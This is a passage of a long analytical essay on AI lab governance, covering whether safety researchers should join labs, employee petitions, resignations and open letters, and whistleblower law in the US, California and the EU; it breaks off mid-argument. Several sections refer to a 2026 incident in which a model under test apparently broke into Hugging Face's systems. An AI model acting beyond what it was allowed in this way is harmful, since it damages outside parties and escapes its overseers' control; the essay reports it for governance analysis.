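The first two rows differ only in how much the company supports her work, but that difference turns a good decision into a bad one. When the company supports only a quarter of the work, her safety advantage over the runner-up shrinks from 4 to 1 and no longer exceeds the extra speed she brings. This is why the superalignment team's experience matters so much. A researcher who took the promise of 20 per cent at face value in July 2023 could have reasoned sensibly and still been wrong about whether joining would do more good than harm. The example is harsh in assuming that she speeds the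 lab up just as much when it neglects her work. If the company ignored everything she did, she might not make its models more useful either, though she could still help it by making it look responsible to recruits and regulators.

Replaceability alone does not justify taking the engineering job. If nobody else would have taken it, she would do a great deal of harm, 9.5 in a million. Because the runner-up would have taken it, the harm she adds falls to 0.5 in a million. The job would be worth taking only if she improved safety enough to outweigh that remaining harm, perhaps by reporting a danger that an unconcerned engineer would have missed. An engineer might do so, but people easily exaggerate how much good they would do by working inside a lab.

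The table also assumes that faster progress is dangerous, and dropping that assumption could reverse several of these results. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours both think slower progress would generally be better, but 80,000 Hours also describes a counterargument. If researchers hold back while the world keeps building computers, progress may later come in a sudden rush, leaving less time to study each generation of models. Someone who finds this convincing might count her contribution to speed as a small benefit, which would make even the engineering job look good. She should want strong evidence for the argument, because anyone offered a large salary has a financial reason to believe it.

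Her decision also depends on what she could do elsewhere. If a nonprofit offered her work worth 4 in a million, after subtracting what its own runner-up would have achieved, she should take that over the best job in the table. Governments and independent research groups now offer many more such jobs than they used to. But the runner-up for her lab job would presumably work somewhere else if she took it. If he would take the nonprofit job, her choice only determines which of them does which job, so what matters is which of them is better suited to the lab.

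An organisation that advises thousands of people has to assess its effect on AI labs differently from an individual choosing a job. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more person would add only a six-thousandth to the field. The same adviser warned that this reasoning does not apply to big actors. If a job board sends a lab fifty strong candidates, the runners-up are stronger too. Raemon was right to hold the job board to a higher standard than someone choosing her own job, because it helps create the pool of applicants that a single researcher can treat as fixed.

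80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case for not doing a harmful job yourself, even if someone else would certainly do it. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but does not think it applies to safety researchers at a harmful company. He knows people at labs he considers more likely than Anthropic to be doing harm overall, and he thinks they are right to work there. A doctor who treats soldiers in an unjust war is in a similar position. We may admire her without thinking better of the war, but we would think differently of her if she started designing weapons.

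### Why the answer differs between labs

Shlegeris's argument is strongest for labs with few safety staff, and he said it did not apply to Anthropic. Many people there would already try to implement reasonable safety measures, so one more person would add little. This situation roughly matches the third row of the table. A researcher might still join Anthropic to develop methods that other companies could copy.

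Anthropic may give safety staff more support than other labs do. Carlsmith preferred it to some competitors because he felt better about its attitude to safety. He thought it was probably doing more good than harm, though he was less confident of this than he would have liked. But if many people worried about AI risk work at one company, they may come to think alike, grow reluctant to criticise their employer, and leave other labs and governments short of expertise. Carlsmith acknowledged that he was adding to this problem, but took the job because he thought it could be done notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else.

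In his explanation, he put the chance that technology of the kind Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also conceded that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with present knowledge. One reader thought this explanation fully justified not working at Anthropic, and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead.

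But a person can consistently believe that nobody should be building a dangerous machine and that, while people are building it, somebody careful should write its instructions. The critic's stronger argument is that an articulate philosopher who wants governments to restrain AI companies might achieve more by saying so full time. Carlsmith did not publish his comparison of the two careers, but he had negotiated some freedom to do both. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write about AI in general without its permission, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said that losing this freedom in practice would be a strong reason to leave.

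### Decisions since 2025

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is probably the best recent evidence that safety staff can change an important decision. A lab with nobody to test the model for unauthorised behaviour might have released it on time. But after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's leaders had strong reasons to want to hear about problems early. The delay is therefore better evidence that labs should have safety staff ready for when leaders want their help than that those staff can stop leaders who don't want it.

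The attack is a less favorable example. It is unclear whether the employees who advised that the test need not stop were safety specialists. If they were, they lacked judgement rather than power, because they were well placed, had seen part of the problem, and still recommended continuing. A lab can employ many worried people and still have this problem, especially if each of them sees only one test.

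Anthropic's most important recent decision about safety was to drop the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Until then, the policy had been a success for the inside strategy. 80,000 Hours thinks that the first version, in 2023, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar rules, much as Karnofsky's theory of exportable measures would predict. In July 2025 Karnofsky said that a lot of his work at Anthropic concerned what to revise in the policy and what its next generation might look like.

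Whatever part he played, safety staff did not necessarily lose an argument over the rewrite, since anyone who shares his view of Anthropic's competitors could sincerely have supported it. Insiders can therefore help loosen a lab's rules as well as tighten them. An outsider who hoped that hiring people worried about AI risk would make the pledge more secure would have been disappointed.

Three months earlier, Carlsmith had written that a company's ability to revise such policies showed the limits of relying on them as competition grew, and that he was wary of any plan that depended on Anthropic doing good at a crippling cost to its business. A researcher who joins a lab today would be wise to judge the job by the low-cost measures she expects to get adopted, and to treat any large sacrifice by the company as a bonus.

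## Employees as a check on AI labs

If OpenAI's employees could overturn their board's decision in November 2023, perhaps employees could also restrain a chief executive. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous needs no legal authority to stop working on it. A chief executive might be easier for staff to defeat than the board was. On the Sunday of the crisis, Murati told Altman in texts reproduced by Internal Tech Emails that a letter from the team wouldn't matter because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Toner, one of those directors, thought the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but a chief executive who hopes to build AGI before his competitors couldn't use that argument to justify losing his staff.

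But OpenAI's staff had help in 2023 that employees would lack if they opposed their chief executive because they wanted a slower, less profitable company. Altman encouraged the petition, senior executives signed it, and Microsoft had jobs and computers ready for everyone. The petition also demanded Altman's reinstatement, which would protect the value of the signatories' shares. Hardly anyone now doubts that staff can cripple an AI lab, but it is much less clear that they would do it for the sake of safety.

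### Speaking up, quitting and threatening to quit

Employees can speak up together, through a petition or an angry staff meeting. This is fairly safe for them, because managers can't easily punish hundreds of people at once, but managers can also ignore it with little risk. It works best when managers care what staff think of them and the demand is specific enough for everyone to see whether they have met it.

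An employee can also resign alone. One departure hardly hurts a company of several thousand people, so it mainly influences outsiders, who will take it more seriously if the person knew the work firsthand and gave something up by leaving. An employee can do this only once, and afterwards has no say in what the remaining staff decide.

A threat to leave together is the strongest of these methods and the hardest to organise. It needs people the lab can't quickly replace, somewhere for them to go, and a demand that would cost the lab less than losing them. Suppose fifty researchers threaten to quit unless their lab delays a model. If the delay would cost $2 billion and losing all fifty would cost $3 billion, managers should give way once they think the threat is more than two-thirds likely to be real. If the delay would cost $5 billion, they should refuse even if they are certain all fifty will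 go. Threats therefore work best for demands that would cost the lab little, and a long halt to a dangerous project would be expensive.

### Brockman's donations

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Fortune (2025) reported that Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among those backing its $100 million campaign for politicians friendly to the AI industry. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of the $50 million they had promised.

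Some OpenAI researchers wanted much stricter rules for AI than the fund did. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the fund, according to an employee cited in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a public statement for staff, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026). The statement, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), said that Brockman had given in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who disliked much of what he had heard about the fund, said he was happy with the statement.

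OpenAI gave up nothing by making the statement, and it left things out. Transformer found that Lehane had advised on setting up the fund. The head of an affiliated group had also written in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". The fund denied ever receiving money from OpenAI, and the group's head may have written "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Even so, the staff had no way to check the assurance they had won.

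By mid-July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). On the company's Slack, employees warned managers that Brockman's donations were hurting its reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, though it is unclear how many employees did so. Brockman eventually said that he would not pay the remaining $25 million and that he regretted how badly the fund's activities had reflected on the company, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which summarises Lovely's report.

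The staff did far more by persuading Brockman than they could have by outspending him, since he withheld more than a hundred times what the seven had given. The warning about Anthropic probably helped, because it gave managers a business reason to listen without anyone having to threaten to leave. But the fund kept his first $25 million, along with $50 million from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman also remained powerful at OpenAI. In August he told the chief revenue officer that her time there was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Giving way to the staff also saved him $25 million, so this is a poor test of whether they could impose a loss.

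A change in OpenAI's lobbying may have mattered more. Employees had expressed disappointment that the company supported an Illinois bill shielding AI developers from liability. Within weeks, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer's account establishes the order of events but not the cause. OpenAI had another possible motive, because it hoped that SB 315 and similar state laws would set the standard for federal ones. If employees caused the change, they persuaded OpenAI to stop seeking a protection that could have been worth a great deal in court.

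### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several competing labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not yet ask any company to slow down, reasoning that each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

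OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost at once. Amodei signed it himself, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can restrain a chief executive, because the signatories asked for something their chief executives also wanted. It may still restrain those executives a little in future, since Altman would find it awkward to lobby against a scheme his company publicly requested.

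The launch-day list of signatories, copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others were perhaps afraid to put their names even to a letter that their own leaders supported.

The signatories were a small minority at each lab. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an unofficial estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The estimate is rough because it relies on LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, but such errors can't explain the gap between 3 per cent and the 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees who signed the November 2023 letter. A lab could easily survive losing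 3 per cent of its staff, though not necessarily these people, since a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed, according to Zvi.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse as experts do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. Zvi shared some of his complaints but thought the organisers could not have said more without losing signatures. Both can be right, since the mild wording brought together people such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thinks the world must coordinate a slowdown to survive, and colleagues who oppose stopping. Because the signatories disagree about when a lab should stop, they could not easily turn the letter into a threat to leave.

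The letter won political support. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed it on 4 August (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). A month later, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs in a letter to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But the race continued, and on 28 August, exactly a month after the first letter came out, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

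### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter while he was a researcher at Anthropic. In early September he resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities. He urged other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions.

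Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though he still has equity in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. His resignation is therefore poor evidence of misconduct, but he did not claim to be exposing any. He said he was not a whistleblower and was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private.

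Two of his colleagues, who could easily check that claim, promptly confirmed it without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

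Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. President Trump answered that the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China accused the American executives of fearmongering. Some supporters of faster development saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he had decided on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. Their help partly explains his reach, but it is not evidence that they planned his departure.

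Coxon's success is hard to repeat. Mrinank Sharma, whom *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) calls Anthropic's head of AI safety, had resigned in February with a warning of his own, but later that month the company dropped its pledge to pause. Coxon's resignation had much more effect even though Sharma was more senior, probably because of its timing. More than a thousand lab employees had expressed concern in July, and by September the public had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and people still inside the labs were willing to vouch for what Coxon said.

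### Shares, replacements and automation

Employees who own shares have a strong reason to want their lab to grow quickly. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires looking for good causes to support. If a long delay cut a lab's value by a tenth, someone with $20 million in shares would lose $2 million. She might reply that she is rich enough to follow her conscience, which is more persuasive once she can sell. Many Anthropic employees will be freer to leave when the restrictions on selling shares after its stock market listing expire. But an employee who plans to give her shares away may feel entitled to protect their value, because she can tell herself that the money will save lives.

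An employee who owns shares in her lab has less money to lose from a coordinated slowdown than from a delay at her lab alone, because a coordinated slowdown would not let competitors overtake it. This may be one reason the July letter attracted so many signatures. It also suggests that employees who own shares will more readily support regulation of every lab than a sacrifice by their own lab.

The second objection is that when worried people leave, less worried people replace them. Resignations therefore weaken both the lab's safety work and later petitions. If a tenth of a lab's researchers would support a delay and half of them quit in protest, the next petition starts with half as many likely signatories. The best reply is that a threat can work without anyone leaving, and that a lab can't replace hundreds of experienced researchers as easily as it replaces one. OpenAI's staff can make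 such a threat credible by pointing to Anthropic as a place they could go. Anthropic's staff find this harder, because many of them already chose it as the most careful lab. Coxon had moved there for that reason, and he left the industry when it disappointed him.

Automation could weaken employees' bargaining position much further. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code. If AI systems did 80 per cent of all a lab's research and people did the rest, losing half the researchers might reduce its output by only a tenth. The danger is smaller at present, because writing code is only part of research, which also involves choosing experiments and checking whether the results are sound. Until AI systems can do that work reliably, the people who do it may be more valuable than before, but they should not expect this to last. If employees ever intend to threaten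 to leave, they have good reason to organise before their employers can manage without them.

### Whether staff have made a lab pay for safety

No public evidence shows that employees have forced a lab to accept a large commercial cost for safety. The strongest candidates are the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, which Nolan attributes partly to the growing concern behind the July letter. But Altman had already said, according to Axios, that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI would probably have paused after such an embarrassing failure whatever its employees thought.

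A dispute with the American military earlier that year comes closer in one respect. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then asked their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic's leaders chose to take a commercial risk, whereas staff at Google and OpenAI were asking for the same restraint while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

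Speaking up may also have become riskier. In October, OpenAI fired several safety team members who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Three of them answered allegations about their dismissal in a public letter, and the company responded with an internal memo and a statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Because the reasons are disputed, the firings are not clear evidence of retaliation, but they could still make colleagues more hesitant to sign future letters.

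Employees could reduce that risk with a conditional pledge. Each would promise to stop work on a particular model unless the lab met a stated safety condition, and a trusted outsider would keep the names secret until, say, 300 people had signed. Nobody would have to go first, which was the main danger for early signatories in 2023. Managers would learn of the pledge only once enough people had signed to disrupt the lab's work. The pledge would need a much more specific demand than "Pacing the Frontier" made, and many who signed that letter might refuse to sign it. Even a failed attempt would be informative, because the outsider could publish how many had signed without naming anyone.

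## Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI labs

An employee can tell someone what she knows even if she can't find 300 colleagues to sign a pledge. In 2023, OpenAI's directors got much of their evidence about Altman from senior staff who were afraid of him, and they kept it private to avoid exposing those sources. Employees, Microsoft and journalists therefore could not check whether the directors' accusation that he had been dishonest was true.

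The fear had some basis. According to thezvi's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, when Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

Whistleblower law might have eased this problem. A witness has less reason to hide if her employer can't lawfully fire her for reporting and she can take her evidence to an official who will examine it confidentially. But in 2023 the law offered little of this to people at AI labs.

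### Dangerous but legal

The law usually protects employees who report illegal conduct, but it may not protect those who report a danger that no law prohibits. AI researchers are often in the second position because few laws govern how a company may train or test a model. Similarly, a chemist who reports her employer for pouring a new solvent into a river may have no protection if nobody has banned it yet, even with good evidence that it is poisonous.

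The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, while private employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress has tended to extend these protections after disasters, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron. California's general law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. New York's is broader and covers significant harm even to a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

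Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had warned the government beforehand that the model might escape, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. Breaking into another company's computers is illegal, but running a badly designed test is not obviously illegal until something goes wrong, and a warning is most useful before then.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

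OpenAI's exit agreement gave departing staff a further reason to keep quiet. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, as Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed on 17 May 2024. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2024). People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all the vested equity they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. A termination letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox's later reporting, gave them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity.

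The secrecy clause may have misled the public more than the ban on criticism did, because people could easily mistake former staff's silence for approval. Christiano was among those who had signed the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to give up his right to criticise OpenAI. He put at risk nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He still owed the company a duty of confidentiality, so he could not reveal its secrets.

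Altman apologised the day after Piper's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The fact that OpenAI had never taken back equity offers limited reassurance, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if it persuades people to sign.

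His claim of ignorance soon looked weaker. The following Wednesday, Vox published company documents bearing his signature, one dated 10 April 2023, according to Business Insider. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Kwon acknowledged in a message to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, roughly when Kokotajlo left.

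Chief executives sign many long documents they haven't read, so Altman's signature shows only that he had the chance to know. A deadline in a short, plainly worded letter is harder to overlook. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further, accusing Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov was working for Anthropic by then, so he is not a neutral witness.

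OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the second report. It said it was contacting former employees to release them from the promise not to criticise it and to assure them that it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg reported that the release covered one-directional agreements, in which only the employee had made such a promise. A forum writer pointed out that nobody had confirmed the message reached every former employee, and anyone the company had left out would still have been unable to say so.

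If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo ultimately lost nothing by refusing, but he could not have known that at the time. He was also lucky that a journalist took up the story, since OpenAI had little legal reason to back down.

### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The seven who gave their names included Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who later told The New Yorker about the breach in India. The four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

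The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested financial interests.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
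4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They accepted that once a proper anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go public immediately.

OpenAI's directors would have gained most from the second principle, which could have brought them evidence from people other than Murati and Sutskever. The Decoder reported that by June 2024 OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee, but that Altman sat on the committee. Because of his seat, an employee with a complaint about him would have wanted to know who read the hotline's messages.

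The signatories also wrote that labs had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", such as unusual boards, would not be enough to change this. They wrote this less than seven months after the crisis, and most of them had worked at OpenAI. Their view was close to the premise-error diagnosis.

### Protection in Washington, California and Brussels

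A company can abandon a voluntary principle when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Legislators have since tried to give lab staff rights that a company can't withdraw. The main attempts are a bill in Congress, a section of SB 53, California's AI safety law, and a reporting channel run by the European Union's AI Office.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 | EU channel |
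|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for breaches of law | Employees, contractors and suppliers of AI providers |
| What they may report | Security lapses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU's AI Act and other harmful practices |
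| To whom | People inside the company, or the federal government, including Congress | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The AI Office |
| Remedy | A claim for relief, with six years to file | Damages, injunctions and legal fees | Confidentiality, and protection from retaliation if EU law governs the contract |
| Status in late 2026 | Pending in the Senate | In force | Open, with protection from retaliation since 2 August |

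Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. His office cited restrictive exit agreements as one reason for the bill in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law to be protected, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

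Twenty-two groups have backed the bill, but it has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

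SB 53 is already law, but it sets a much higher bar. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. An engineer who saw a 5 per cent chance of a $2 billion disaster might therefore qualify, if a court thought 5 per cent was enough to make the risk material, while a colleague who was nearly certain of a $900 million disaster would not, even though the expected damage was about nine times as high. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the definition covers cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not those that a person directs it to carry out.

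Employees have another way to report problems, which may prove more useful. SB 53 forbids large labs from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a lab promises to run a certain test and skips it, it has broken the law, and any employee can report this to the authorities without estimating how many people might die. Each safety promise a lab publishes therefore adds to what its staff may lawfully report, though a lab can limit this by promising less.

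The large labs must also run an anonymous internal channel. Employees who use it get monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the company need not show an officer or director any report that accuses him. This offers limited protection, because the law does not clearly forbid the company from showing him the report.

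It is much less clear what happens after an employee reports a danger to the state. The Institute for Law & AI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. An employee could therefore use her rights correctly, keep her job and still see the dangerous project continue.

The EU channel gives better assurances about the response. The AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Whistleblowers can send documents and answer questions anonymously. But only people whose contracts fall under EU law are protected from retaliation, according to the whistleblower support group AIWI. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office evidence about her employer, but she would have to rely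 on anonymity for protection.

It is unclear whether anyone has used the Californian or European rules to report a lab. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no count of reports, and most reports would stay confidential. If officials published yearly totals, outsiders could at least see whether staff trust the channels enough to use them.

SB 53's protections may not last either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a package in the House of Representatives would bring California's frontier safety law under federal control. The draft package had its own whistleblower protections, so lab employees could gain or lose from the change, depending on what Congress keeps.

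### November 2023 under these rules

Most of what Murati, Sutskever and their colleagues told the board would fall outside all of these rules. An executive who tells two people contradictory things or bullies subordinates may be unfit to run a company, but he has not created a catastrophic risk or a specific danger to the public. The directors thought Altman's character mattered because of what OpenAI might build later, and whistleblower law deals poorly with such remote dangers.

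The complaints about safety processes would fare better. According to thezvi's summary of the Journal's account, Altman said OpenAI's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one. If something similar happened today at a lab whose published framework required such approval, an employee could report a breach of SB 53. Without that requirement, she would have to argue that the missing reviews threatened a catastrophe, which would be hard to show for a model that then caused no great harm.

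The anonymous channel might have helped the directors more than any right to sue. Several employees could have described incidents independently, which would have let the directors check what Murati and Sutskever had told them. The channel would have done less to hide Murati, because much of the evidence was screenshots from her own Slack account and Altman could have guessed the source at once. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, and SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying.

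Stronger protection would also have weakened the directors' best reason for withholding their evidence, because they could have assured the executives that the law protected them. But it would not have won over Murati, who wanted Altman back.

Toner would have had even less protection as a director. SB 53 protects employees but, unlike some other whistleblower regimes, does not cover board members. The federal bill covers employees and contractors, so it would not obviously help her either. Her October 2023 paper was also public, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. If her colleagues had voted her off the board for writing it, she would probably have had no claim under either measure. Kolter and Christiano would face the same gap if they took a warning about OpenAI to the press.

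SB 53 would have done little for Kokotajlo, though it was presumably meant to protect people like him. Its whistleblower section forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and the section does not clearly forbid a company from buying a former employee's promise not to criticise it to anyone other than the authorities.

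### Trade secrets, false alarms and quiet retaliation

Labs can reasonably object that whistleblowers may reveal trade secrets. This is a safety risk as well as a commercial one, since a leaked training method could help a less careful company catch up, and Christiano himself wants labs to protect their research secrets better. Protecting only confidential reports to officials would largely answer this objection, but an employee whose report officials ignored would have no protected next step. The fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter would let her go public at that point, though she and her employer might disagree about whether the process had failed. A deadline would make this easier to settle. For example, the law could let her publish a summary without technical details if officials had not answered within six months.

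Another worry is that nervous employees will raise false alarms. When the "Right to Warn" letter came out, Platformer found its accusations thin, but suggested this was because the signatories' agreements stopped them from saying more. In an accompanying press interview, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint. He said some colleagues thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into its Bing search engine before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied. He now looks less mistaken, because two major investigations have since described an unapproved release in India that seems to be the same episode.

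Some warnings will turn out to be wrong, especially those from people who see only one part of a project. The American measures therefore require whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief in what they report. A regulator who checks a mistaken report in private also does the company little harm. But the regulator needs staff who can tell a dangerous result from an ordinary bug. If California's attorney general received 200 reports and had nobody who understood them, the few serious ones could easily be missed.

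The fear of informal retaliation is the hardest to address. A manager can leave an employee out of meetings, give her dull work or tell other labs that she is difficult, and each step is hard to prove. Even the reason for a dismissal can be unclear. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation.

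The penalties are also small. California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating. If an employee holds $2 million in shares she can't yet sell, and sees a one-in-five chance that reporting a danger will cost her all of them, her expected loss is $400,000, forty times the maximum fine. She could sue for damages, but only after losing her income, and against a company that can afford to fight for years. Unlike EU law, SB 53 does not protect her relatives, although many couples in the San Francisco Bay Area both work in AI. The federal bill would not offer rewards like those the American securities regulator pays for reports of fraud. Rewards could make up for a damaged career, but they would also encourage weak reports.

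SB 53 makes it easier for a dismissed whistleblower to win in court. She needs to show only that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. Her employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The safety staff whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 could test this rule if any of them had reported a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law beforehand. A judge could order temporary relief while such a case continued, and would have to consider whether the firings had deterred their colleagues from speaking up.

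## Outside regulation as the replacement for self-governance

A whistleblower's report achieves little unless it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that governments should have that power. They argued for this in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, published in The Economist on 26 May 2024, six months after they lost their seats.

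### The argument in The Economist

The two former directors had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, as Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports. Spelled out, their argument for changing their minds has four steps:

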